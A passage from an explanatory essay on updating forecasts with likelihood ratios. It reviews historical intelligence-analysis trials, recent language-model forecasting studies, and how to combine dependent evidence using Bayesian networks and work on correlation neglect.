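This method is only as good as the conditional forecast. A forecaster who neglects base rates may say 70% instead of 40%, and the formula will then give an inflated ratio of 12. The method also fails if the event includes the outcome. A ratio for "the leader resigns and the government falls" wouldn't measure how strongly a resignation predicts a fall.

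The method is good for comparing people who start from different priors, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done with AI risk. If an event moves one person from 2% to 7% and another from 30% to 60%, their likelihood ratios are 3.7 and 3.5, so they treat it as similarly strong evidence even though one probability rose 5 points and the other 30.

An event with a large likelihood ratio may not be worth watching if it's unlikely to happen. The essay ranks events by mutual information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. In the coalition example, the resignation question has a mutual information of about 0.065 bits. A leaked letter that would raise the forecast to 90% has a ratio of 47, but if it has only a 1% chance of appearing, its mutual information is about 0.020 bits.

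### How specifically to describe the evidence

The forecaster also has to decide which details to include in the evidence, such as that the resignation happened on a Tuesday, by letter, after a bad by-election. Each added detail makes the description less probable under both hypotheses. If one resignation in five happens on a Tuesday under either hypothesis, including the day reduces the probabilities from 1/2 and 1/7 to 1/10 and 1/35. The ratio is still 3.5, so a small numerator is not in itself evidence against the hypothesis.

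Very specific descriptions are hard to work with because few people can tell by feel whether something has a probability of 3 in 100,000 or 1 in 100,000. It's easier to leave out details that are equally probable under either hypothesis, but details that favour one should stay in. If the resignation letter blames the coalition's budget, for example, the likelihood ratio should probably be higher than if it cites ill health.

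The worst mistake is to describe the evidence differently in the two halves of the ratio. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that the leader resigns if the government falls, and a 1% chance that the leader resigns by letter over the budget if the government survives. The ratio of 50 is meaningless because the two probabilities are for different events.

Heuer's advice to record what is missing also applies here. ENFSI gives the example of two rare fibres on a victim that match a suspect's jacket. If an attack would have left a large number of fibres, finding only two may be evidence that the suspect was not the attacker, even though the match sounds incriminating.

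### Judging ratios after the event

Once something has happened, it tends to seem less surprising than it would have the day before. A forecaster who has just read about the resignation may think the leader was bound to go, and estimate its probability at 0.8 if the government falls and 0.4 if it survives. The likelihood ratio then drops from 3.5 to 2. They can catch this by calculating the chance of a resignation that the new numbers imply for the day before. With a 16% prior, it is 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.4, or 46%. If the forecaster or a betting market had put the chance at 20% that day, the new numbers are too high.

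Knowing the outcome can distort the ratio in the other direction. After the government has fallen, the resignation looks like an early sign of its collapse, and it's easy to forget the other reasons leaders resign. This raises the estimated numerator and lowers the estimated denominator. Anyone who assigns ratios to historical cases faces this problem.

Forensic scientists try to avoid hindsight bias by estimating probabilities before they examine the evidence, which ENFSI calls pre-assessment. They list the possible findings and estimate the probability of each under both hypotheses, at least to within an order of magnitude. They can refine the numbers later but must document why. If the results are already known, a colleague who hasn't seen them may make the assessment.

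Examiners may also change the question after seeing the result. In one ENFSI example, a suspect allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects a lot of glass from both panes on the suspect's clothes. The examiner finds only two fragments, which match one pane. Suppose a result like this would occur 2% of the time if the suspect kicked the window and 1% of the time if the suspect had nothing to do with it, giving a ratio of 2. If the examiner instead asks whether the fragments came from that pane, and 1 in 100 other sources would match, the ratio is 100. ENFSI says switching questions in this way would be misleading, because the court wants to know whether the suspect kicked the window.

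Conditional forecasts made in advance give forecasters the same protection. If the event has already happened, they can ask someone who hasn't heard about it or look up forecasts made before it happened.

### Asking a language model

Forecasters can also ask a language model for the probabilities, or for events worth asking about. The essay on conditional forecasting describes a small trial of the second use at Manifest 2023, a forecasting event. Half the room wrote intermediate questions that might help predict a distant outcome, such as the share of married couples in 2050 who will be same-sex. The other half judged the questions by making forecasts, without knowing which ones came from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. On average, the model's questions were more informative than the participants'. The trial didn't test the accuracy of the model's ratios, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker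 than the models of 2025 and 2026.

Forecasts from newer models need the same checks as people's forecasts. A forecaster can ask for the unconditional forecast, the forecasts with and without the event, and the probability of the event in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, should equal the unconditional forecast. Forecasts that pass this check are consistent but may still be wrong.

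Hindsight is harder to remove, because a model trained on reports of the resignation or the government's fall may use them even when told to ignore them. For past events, a fairer test uses a model trained only on text from before the event. For future events, the forecaster can record the model's probabilities now and compare them with what happens.

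## Trials of updating with judged likelihood ratios

Judging likelihood ratios carefully does not guarantee a better forecast, so researchers have tested the method by asking people to judge the ratios, combining them using Bayes' rule, and comparing the result with people's overall judgment. Psychologists and intelligence analysts ran the best-known trials in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers have recently tried similar ideas with language models. Most of the older trials measured how far the two answers differed, not which was more accurate.

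### Probabilistic Information Processing

Ward Edwards became convinced by the poker chip experiments that people infer too little from a body of evidence. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report for the US Air Force, describes a system in which people choose the hypotheses and experts judge a likelihood ratio for each incoming report. A computer multiplies the ratios and displays the resulting odds. Edwards thought arithmetic "should never be done by men when there is a machine handy".

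He tested the system, known as PIP, in a simulated warning centre. Students learned the history of an imaginary 1975 and then worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. The students compared continued peace with five hypotheses about wars that might break out within 30 days. In a typical report, submarines left Vladivostok, probably for a routine exercise.

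Edwards's team had planned to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis. When the researchers tried this themselves, their answers depended mostly on irrelevant details, such as whether the candied flowers on a cake at a diplomatic reception were edelweiss. The team asked for likelihood ratios instead, because irrelevant details don't change the ratio.

The final sample was 34 students in four groups, and everyone started with odds of 5:1 in favour of peace over each war. Eight students judged only likelihood ratios and never saw the running total. The others combined the evidence in their heads after each report. Ten of them gave odds, six gave probabilities, and ten named a fair price for insurance against each war. Edwards meant the insurance task to resemble the way commanders normally work.

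The groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, but the computer's odds were much more extreme. For each of the computer's odds in the left column, the table shows the other groups' odds, as predicted by lines fitted to the final odds.

| Computer, from judged ratios | Students' odds | Students' probabilities, as odds | Insurance prices, as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 for war | 4:1 for war | 4.6:1 for war | 1.9:1 for war |
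| 19:1 for war | 2:1 for war | 2.4:1 for war | 1.2:1 for war |
| Even | 1.7:1 for peace | 1.3:1 for peace | 1.9:1 for peace |
| 19:1 for peace | 6:1 for peace | 4:1 for peace | 4.2:1 for peace |

Edwards concluded that PIP was more than twice as efficient as its nearest rival, meaning that the same evidence moved the odds further. He couldn't measure accuracy because his team had invented the reports, and nobody knew how often the events in them happen before a war. He also refused to treat the scenario writer's intention as the truth, since the link between a report and a war might exist only in the writer's mind.

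Overreaction would also raise a student's score on his measure. A student who doubled every weight of evidence would look twice as efficient, however wrong the ratios were. Most of the reports were nearly worthless as evidence, and Augenblick and colleagues later found that people overreact to weak evidence, so the students' ratios may have been too large.

In a follow-up with 11 of the students, some could see the running odds while they judged the ratios and others could not. On a logarithmic scale, the final odds of those who could see them moved only about 65% as far as the others' did. Edwards suspected that they were partly choosing ratios to reach a total they already had in mind. A forecaster who wants independent judgments of the evidence should probably write down the ratios before calculating the posterior.

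### A test with correct answers

Edwards's report includes a smaller experiment by Larry Phillips in which the correct ratios were known from a computer count. Six student newspaper editors looked at 30 pairs of letters and judged how much more often each pair began a word than ended one in their own editorials. In the count, TH, for example, began words about 12 times as often as it ended them. The editors then saw sequences of ten pairs, drawn either from the beginnings of words or from the endings, and gave the odds that each sequence came from one source rather than the other.

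The editors' overall judgments were far too cautious. Their odds were about a twentieth of the correct odds for sequences drawn from beginnings, and less than a thousandth for sequences drawn from endings. Because the same people also judged the likelihood ratios, Phillips could compare the two methods directly.

Multiplying the editors' ratios gave mixed results at first. In one case the odds favored the wrong source, and in another they were more extreme than the correct odds. The editors tended to overestimate how often a pair began words, and multiplying the ratios compounds this error. If every ratio is too high by a factor of 1.32, as one editor's were on average, the odds after ten items are too high by a factor of 16.

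Once Phillips removed each editor's average bias, the calculated odds fell between the editors' own odds and the correct ones. But he could do this only because he knew the correct ratios, and forecasters of wars or new technologies don't know them. The experiment supports Edwards's claim that people combine evidence too cautiously, but it also shows that a small bias shared by many ratios can make the combined odds badly wrong.

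Edwards also describes two earlier studies in which people worked out which of several targets an enemy was bombing. When the problem was simple, calculating from people's likelihoods favoured the correct target sooner than their direct estimates did. When the researchers made it more complicated, the calculation did slightly worse. The participants seemed to be using a simpler model of the bombing than the researchers had in mind.

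### The CIA and the Cuban missiles

Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, thought the method could help with warnings of war. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, he reports that when the Michigan students' likelihood ratios implied odds of 19:1 for war, the students typically judged the odds to be about 2:1. When the ratios implied 19:1 for peace, the students said about 6:1. He concluded that their overall estimates contradicted their readings of the evidence.

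Those figures match Edwards's table, where they come from different people. The students who judged the ratios did not give overall odds, so the comparison cannot show that any of them contradicted themselves. Phillips's editors provide better evidence of such contradictions, as does a 1965 study of nurses that Edwards describes. The nurses judged how patients were doing after operations, and multiplying their ratios gave considerably higher odds than their own final probabilities implied.

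In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence applied the method to the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, estimating the odds that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The office started from odds of 10:1 against as of January 1962, then updated them with the evidence available at the time, giving each item a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union had a ratio of 1:1.2, slightly against a shipment. A Cuban's boast that in September his country would be the "buckle" in a belt of bases had a ratio of 1.5:1 in favour.

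By mid-September 1962 the calculated odds were 3:1 against the missiles being in Cuba, which agreed with the intelligence estimate published that month. By the end of the first week of October the odds were even. Later that month, aerial photographs confirmed that the missiles were there, so the estimate had been wrong and the calculation had been moving in the right direction.

The result is encouraging, but the analysts who assigned the ratios in 1967 already knew what had happened. The starting odds also mattered a great deal. Between January and early October, the evidence multiplied the odds of missiles by 10. That would have produced a 17% chance of missiles from starting odds of 50:1 against, and a 77% chance from 3:1 against. Zlotnick acknowledged that there were too few separate items to outweigh the starting odds, because the analysts had combined reports of the same event. He suggested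 that an analyst in this position might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. He also recommended repeating the calculation with several sets of ratios, and saw the method as a check on ordinary analysis rather than a replacement for it.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* explains why it is hard to run a better test. Analysts who replay an old crisis can't fully forget how it ended. Working on current events avoids hindsight, but usually nothing dramatic happens, and a warning system is meant to catch the rare surprise. Nobody can choose the surprises in advance, so it takes many trials to collect a few useful ones, and a few would not be enough to compare the average performance of the two methods.

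The CIA's tests also uncovered some practical problems, one of which is that evidence goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union gave an assurance that its military aid to Cuba was defensive. This was some evidence of Soviet policy that summer, but governments change their minds, so it was weaker evidence of policy months later.

Another problem is evidence that affects the outcome instead of reflecting it. President Kennedy publicly warned that the United States would take a grave view of missiles in Cuba. An analyst might raise the odds of missiles because Kennedy was more likely to issue the warning if they were coming. But Kennedy hoped the warning would deter the Soviet Union, which would lower the odds. Zlotnick's solution was to assume even odds before the warning and ask what the odds would be after it. When the prior odds are even, the posterior odds equal the likelihood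 ratio, so the analyst can enter the answer into the formula. Zlotnick admitted that this goes against the spirit of the method, because analysts must judge the hypotheses again.

### A live test on the Sino-Soviet border

In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes an experiment that began before the outcome was known. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the probability of an attack during September. Four said 20% to 35%, one said 40%, and Analyst B said 85%.

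Each week in September, the analysts gave a new overall probability. They also listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers combined the lists, trying to keep the events roughly independent. Each analyst then estimated how probable each event was if the Soviet Union was going to attack and if it wasn't. They also estimated how likely each event was to have happened, since the analysts sometimes disagreed about the raw intelligence. A modified form of Bayes' theorem turned these numbers into a second probability, which became the prior for the following week.

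There was no attack, so lower probabilities were more accurate. The calculated probability was always lower than the analyst's own overall estimate for five of the six analysts, and always higher for Analyst B. Fisk compared the two sets of probabilities in retrospect. All six analysts were forecasting the same event, so this was effectively a single trial.

In a single case where no attack happens, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability looks best. Suppose the real chance of an attack was 20%. A forecaster who said 5% would look better than one who said 20% in four cases out of five, but would have a worse average squared error over many such cases (0.18 compared with 0.16). Fisk did not claim that the method forecasts better, and noted that no axiom guarantees that repeatedly applying Bayes' theorem to analysts' judgments will improve warnings.

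He was more confident about its value as a record. Before the experiment, analysts accused each other of overlooking crucial facts, and nobody could check whether they were right. Afterward, they might still disagree, but they knew what they disagreed about. For example, Analyst B had treated a visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while Analyst E had taken it as strong evidence against war.

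### Regular reports on the Middle East

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method for regular reports. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, on war between the Soviet Union and China, and on war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Middle East series ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976 and covered four possibilities for the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack, an Israeli attack, or an Egyptian decision to abandon its disengagement agreement with Israel.

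In each round, the analysts submitted items of evidence and a coordinator merged them into one list. Each analyst then judged, working alone, how probable each item was under every hypothesis. The office calculated each analyst's probabilities separately and published the evidence with a chart of the results, including the range of disagreement.

Schweitzer gives an example with only two hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the probability of this remark at 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.80 if it isn't, which raises the 10% to 12%.

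Small errors on weak items like this compound. Ten independent remarks with the same ratio would raise the probability from 10% to 48%, but only to about 22% if the analyst had said 0.90 instead of 0.80.

Schweitzer thought it would be hard to know the method's predictive value until one of the hypothesized attacks took place, since the reports had mostly predicted that nothing would happen, and nothing did. The calculated probabilities moved toward "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, but he gives no accuracy score. As with Fisk's trial, we can't tell whether the earlier shift reflected good judgment or overconfidence.

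He also admits that some analysts needed constant retraining to use probabilities sensibly. The reports were at least three days old when readers got them, so the process was too slow for a crisis. When the charts showed which line belonged to which analyst, a few analysts chose their probabilities to steer the result. The office then removed the names from the calculated chart and gave analysts a second chart where they could show their hunches under their own names.

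Another difficulty was that "the next 30 days" kept moving, so old evidence had been judged against a different deadline. The office dropped the old items and recalculated from the analysts' original probabilities, which it updated from time to time, using evidence from a fixed period. To account for the absence of news, it sometimes asked how likely it was under each hypothesis that only the listed events would occur.

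### An Israeli report and its readers

Good probabilities don't help if decision-makers ignore them. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes an analysis for Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Alon, while the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was mediating between Israel and Egypt. Alon wanted to know what would happen if the talks failed. Zvi Lanir ran a research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was already studying errors of judgment.

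The team interviewed 19 intelligence analysts, academics and other ministry staff, usually for about three hours each. The interviewees estimated the probability of 22 events, such as war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan, if the talks succeeded and if they failed in various ways. No one used a formula to combine these answers, but one could calculate a likelihood ratio from conditional forecasts of this kind.

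The main finding was that failure would make war more likely. When the ministry's director-general heard how much more likely war with Syria would be, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." But Israel had lost more than 2,300 soldiers in the 1973 war, so a ten-point increase in the probability of a war with similar losses would mean an expected loss of more than 230 additional soldiers. Alon called the probabilities "interesting", but the parts he found useful were a few judgments and arguments that surprised him and made him think harder.

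When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later, they decided that the estimates themselves were flawed. The respondents had said that failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. Yet they would surely have agreed that a war could bring down fragile governments. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the respondents, asked how probable each event was if the talks failed, had answered the easier question of whether the failure would directly cause it.

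The same mistake could distort a likelihood ratio calculated from conditional forecasts, because such a ratio should include indirect effects. Lanir and Kahneman report how people answered and what readers noticed, but not an accuracy score. They thought the probabilities were implausibly close to 50%, but that changes in such estimates over time could still be informative.

### Language models

Forecasts by language models are much easier to score, because researchers can ask the models many questions that have already been resolved, provided their training data ended before the events. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts this way, using 100 yes-or-no questions that closed in December 2024 and four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B.

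In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and then told it to adjust that frequency for the particular case. In another, they encouraged Bayesian reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% on every question scores 0.25. The table compares some of the prompts with a plain request for a forecast.

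| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4 points | – |
| Frequency-based reasoning | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The improvements in the middle three rows were too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers corrected for the number of prompts. The Bayesian prompt clearly did harm, and the effect was large compared with the differences between the four models, whose average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

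The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts of the 38 prompts, meaning those furthest from 50%. Edwards's measure would have counted this as efficiency, but these forecasts were scored against real outcomes and were less accurate. Some questions were close to coin flips, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, and bold forecasts on those are usually a mistake. Boldness doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy, though, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% without making them worse.

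The experiment used a single prompt to have the model judge the evidence and produce the final number. Edwards wanted to divide these two jobs, and because they were combined, the fault could lie in the model's ratios, its arithmetic or both. A second study by Schoenegger and colleagues added combined prompts and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and again found no prompt that reliably improved accuracy. All of these models are much weaker than those of 2026, which may respond differently.

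A more recent system has done better by updating in steps. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a language-model agent that searches for information and keeps a "belief state", a probability plus a structured written summary of the evidence. On 400 historical test cases, each pairing a question with a forecast date, the agent had the best overall accuracy of the outside agents compared and was the only method to significantly beat a baseline built from crowd forecasts and past frequencies.

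Murphy calls the updating "Bayesian-inspired" and not exact, so this result supports recording the evidence and revising the probability as more comes in, but not necessarily multiplying judged ratios. Tests on past questions also have a hindsight problem like the one in the Cuban replay, because a search can return a page written after the outcome. To guard against this, Murphy used search tools that account for the forecast date and checked for leaked answers.

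## Evidence items that depend on each other

Turing multiplied the likelihood ratios of separate items of evidence in his calculation about the dead man, and the CIA did the same in its replay of the Cuban missile crisis. Multiplying gives the right odds if the items are conditionally independent. Otherwise the forecaster needs to know how the items are connected, because the correct combined ratio can be far above or below the product.

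### When ratios can be multiplied

Two items of evidence are conditionally independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. It's easy to check only one of these conditions.

Items of evidence that are independent under each hypothesis may still tend to occur together. A red chip from one of Edwards's urns suggests that the urn holds mostly red chips, which makes another red chip more likely. But for someone who already knows which urn it is, one draw does not change the probability of red on the next, as long as each chip is put back.

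*Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) gives an example from a criminal case. The DNA profile of a crime-scene sample occurs in 1 person in 100, so a match with the defendant has a likelihood ratio of 100. An eyewitness identifies the defendant with probability 0.5 if the DNA is his and 0.1 if it isn't, a ratio of 5. If the witness knows nothing about the DNA test, the two ratios multiply to 500. In the English case R v Adams, the defence used the same method to combine a DNA match with an alibi and the victim's failure to pick out the defendant.

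### The rule for dependent items

If the items may depend on each other, the general rule is

**joint ratio = ratio of the first item × ratio of the second item given the first**

Both probabilities in the last ratio are conditional on the first item of evidence. Fenton and Neil change their example so that the witness hears about the DNA match before looking at the defendant. The witness now identifies him with probability 0.9 if the DNA is his and 0.3 if it isn't. The ratio for the identification falls from 5 to 3, and the joint ratio falls from 500 to 300.

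Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 10% chance of finding a buyer within a year. The company hires an investment bank, and a few days later its share price jumps. Each event has probability 0.8 if a sale is coming and 0.2 if not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the ratios gives 16, which would raise the forecast from 10% to 64%.

But investors also know that the company has hired a bank, and many buy shares for that reason, whether or not a sale follows. After the hiring, a jump has probability 0.9 if a sale is coming and 0.6 if not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The joint ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6, which raises the forecast to 40%. The table shows all four combinations of events.

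| What happens | If a sale is coming | If not | Ratio | Ratio if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a bank, shares jump | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 16 |
| Hires a bank, no jump | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| No bank, shares jump | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| No bank, no jump | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1/6 | 1/16 |

The link between the events also weakens the evidence against a sale. If neither event happens, the forecast falls from 10% to 1.8%, whereas it would fall to 0.7% if the events were independent.

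A link between two items doesn't always change the joint ratio. Here, hiring a bank triples the probability of a jump if no sale is coming (from 0.2 to 0.6), but raises it only slightly if one is (from 0.8 to 0.9). If it raised both probabilities by the same factor, the joint ratio would still be 16.

The rule also works for longer lists, as long as the forecaster estimates each new ratio assuming that all the earlier items have happened. The order doesn't change the result, so the forecaster can choose the order that makes the probabilities easiest to judge.

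### Items that are stronger together

Dependence can also make the joint ratio larger than the product. Suppose police want to know whether two suspects met on Tuesday afternoon. Phone records show that each of them spent the afternoon in one of the town's 50 cafés, and beforehand each was equally likely to choose any of them. Both were in the café at the station. Each suspect had a 1/50 probability of being there whether or not they met, so each item of evidence has a ratio of 1. But given that one was there, the other was certain to be there if they met and had a 1/50 probability of being there if they didn't. The joint ratio is therefore 50, while the product of the separate ratios is 1.

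Political forecasts can have a milder form of this. Suppose an army moves field hospitals to a border and also builds up its stocks of blood. Each step has probability 0.6 if an attack is coming and 0.3 if not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. In peacetime the army might do either for an exercise but seldom does both. If it has already moved the hospitals, the probability that it also builds up blood stocks is 0.8 if an attack is coming and 0.1 if not, a ratio of 8. The joint ratio is therefore 2 × 8 = 16, whereas treating the two steps as independent would give 2 × 2 = 4.

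If Fenton and Neil's witness knows about the DNA match, an identification is weaker evidence, but a failure to recognize the defendant is stronger evidence. If the witness hasn't heard about the match, that failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, which lowers the joint ratio from 100 to about 56. If the witness has heard about it, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, and the joint ratio falls to about 14.

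### Bayesian networks

With more than a few items, it is hard to remember which ones affect which. A Bayesian network is a diagram that records these influences. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether the company hires a bank. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second, and the arrows can't form a loop.

Each node also has a probability table. A node with no arrows pointing to it needs only a prior probability. Any other node needs a probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

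The company example has three nodes. Arrows run from "a sale is coming" to both "hires a bank" and "shares jump", and from "hires a bank" to "shares jump". The table for the sale contains the 10% prior, and the table for the bank contains 0.8 and 0.2. The table for the share price needs four numbers, 0.9 and 0.6 if the company has hired a bank and 0.4 and 0.1 if it hasn't. Without the arrow from the bank to the share price, that table would need only two numbers, and we could multiply the ratios.

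### A common cause behind several signs

Two items can depend on each other even if neither influences the other, because the same cause may produce both. For example, a network for whether AGI will exist by some date could have the node "AI companies have found a much better way to train models" at the top. One arrow runs from this node to "AGI by the date", and four more run to signs of progress: models pass harder exams, models finish longer programming tasks, AI companies' sales rise, and AI tools write more of the companies' own code. There are no other arrows.

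We can use invented numbers to work out how much these signs should change the forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies have found the better method. The probability of AGI by the date is 30% if they have and 5% if they haven't, which makes it 10% overall. Each sign has a 90% chance of appearing if they have the better method and a 30% chance if they don't, since older methods also produce some progress.

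The first sign multiplies the odds of a better method by 3, from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. The probability of AGI is then 0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 5%, or about 16%. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 when judged directly as evidence for AGI. The table compares the network's answer with the answer from multiplying these ratios. The last row shows a hypothetical case with ten signs of the same kind.

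| Signs seen | Probability of a better method | AGI, from the network | AGI, from multiplying ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 69% | 22% | 24% |
| 4 | 95% | 29% | 47% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 30% | 95% |

Multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios causes a small error with two signs but a large one with ten. No number of these signs can raise the probability of AGI above 30%, because they can only make the forecaster sure that companies have the better method. After four signs, the forecaster is 95% sure of that. Raising the probability above 30% takes evidence about something else, such as whether the new method also gives models the skills they still lack.

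A network can also give the joint ratio for a group of items, even when the items bear on the hypothesis only through other uncertain events. Fenton and Neil recommend entering the evidence into network software, reading off the posterior, and dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. For the two signs in the table, this gives a joint ratio of 2.6, compared with 2.8 from multiplying their separate ratios. If no arrow points to the hypothesis, the prior doesn't affect the joint ratio, so the user can set the prior to 1/2, which makes the posterior odds equal to the joint ratio. In one of their networks, which allows for doubts about how police collected the DNA sample, the joint ratio is 94.79 whether the prior is 1/1001 or 1/2.

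### Two causes of one event

Dependence also arises when two causes can produce the same event. In the coalition example, the junior party's leader resigns with probability 1/2 if the government will fall and 1/7 if it will survive, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Suppose 2% of leaders fall seriously ill, whether or not the government will fall, and an ill leader always resigns. News of an illness would by itself have a ratio of 1.

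After a resignation, though, news of an illness changes the forecast a lot. Among leaders who resign, 4% are ill if the government is about to fall (0.02 / 0.5), compared with 14% if it will survive (0.02 × 7). The ratio for the illness, given the resignation, is 4/14, and multiplying it by the resignation's ratio of 3.5 gives a joint ratio of 1. The illness fully explains the resignation, so the forecast returns to the base rate, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

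### Finding shared causes

A forecaster who has drawn a network can follow the arrows backward from each item. If the paths from two items meet at a node other than the hypothesis, the items share a cause, and multiplying their ratios may be wrong. Multiplying may also be wrong if an arrow runs directly from one item to the other, as in the company example. If the forecaster already knows whether the shared cause is present, its effects become independent. In the AI network, someone who knows that companies have the better method can ignore the four signs.

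A rougher method, which needs no diagram, is to assume the hypothesis is false and look for the most likely reason the first item happened anyway. If that reason would also make the second item more likely, the items are probably dependent. For instance, a leader's resignation and public quarrels among the party's members of parliament may both be evidence that the government will fall. If the government is going to survive, a bad by-election could still explain both, so the quarrels add less evidence than they seem to.

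Evidence items can also share a cause because a hypothesis covers several possibilities. "AGI does not arrive by the date" includes both AGI soon afterward and AGI never, which is why the second of two similar items counted for less than the first in the earlier example. Another common case of dependence is news reports that trace back to one source.

### Reusable structures and the extra numbers

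Designing a Bayesian network from scratch for every case is slow and leaves many choices to the designer. Fenton, Neil and Lagnado (2012), in *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks*, propose building legal arguments from a small number of recurring fragments, which they call idioms. The simplest has one arrow, from a hypothesis that nobody can observe directly to a piece of evidence. Others deal with alibis, where a witness may be more likely to lie if the defendant is guilty, and with evidence that depends on other evidence. For example, if two cameras filmed the same dark doorway, the poor light could make both pictures misleading.

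These fragments help people decide where the arrows go, but someone still has to fill in the probability tables. A forecaster needs 20 probabilities for ten yes-or-no items that are conditionally independent, two for each item. If every item might depend on every other, the forecaster needs 2,046. The AI network with ten signs needs 23: one for the better training method, two for AGI and 20 for the signs. If AGI also had an arrow to each sign, the network would need 43.

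Few forecasters could make 2,046 sensible judgments, or even 43, so every usable network leaves out some real connections, which is reasonable when those connections are weak. Often it's enough to group the items that share a strong cause and judge each group as a single item. For the four signs of progress, the forecaster estimates the probability of seeing all four if AGI arrives by the date, and the probability of seeing all four if it doesn't, rather than finding a ratio for each sign. This takes only two judgments, though they are harder than judgments about one sign.

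### Correlation neglect

People often count a shared source several times even when they know about it, a mistake called correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three messages, each averaging A's estimate with one other computer's. Participants knew how the messages worked and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

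In one task, the four estimates were 12 (from computer A), 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12 and its average with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). They could recover the original estimates by doubling each average and subtracting 12. Someone who averaged the four numbers this group saw would get 9.9, which gives computer A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median guess was 8 in the group that saw the original estimates and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting.

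Most people either corrected for the shared estimate almost completely or ignored the problem. Enke and Zimmermann measured this on a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means none. In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report these medians for the different versions of the experiment:

| Version | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.05 |
| Averaged messages | 0.68 |
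| Averaged messages, triple rewards | 0.65 |
| Averaged messages, free choice of when to start | 0.24 |
| Two computers, one averaged message | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three messages | 0.25 |

Tripling the rewards made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't improve their answers. The size of the effect is uncertain, since it was much smaller when people could start whenever they felt ready. Participants seemed able to do the arithmetic. The version with two computers and three messages required no more calculation than the version with one message, yet people made larger mistakes. In another version, the same people worked with both the original estimates and the averaged messages, and the vast majority answered correctly. Apparently, the difficulty is in noticing the overlap. Drawing a network might help forecasters notice it, though this experiment didn't test that.

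Guesses in this experiment were still right on average, because computer A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. But they moved too far toward that estimate. Similarly, a forecaster who multiplies the likelihood ratios of several signs that share a cause will usually end up too far from the base rate.

People who neglect the correlation between pieces of evidence can give that evidence too much or too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones.

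### Two weak signals of a rare event

People also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much independent items add to each other. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, by Piccione and Rubinstein, describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two conditionally independent tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The problem is to find the probability that a newborn who tests positive on both has the trait.

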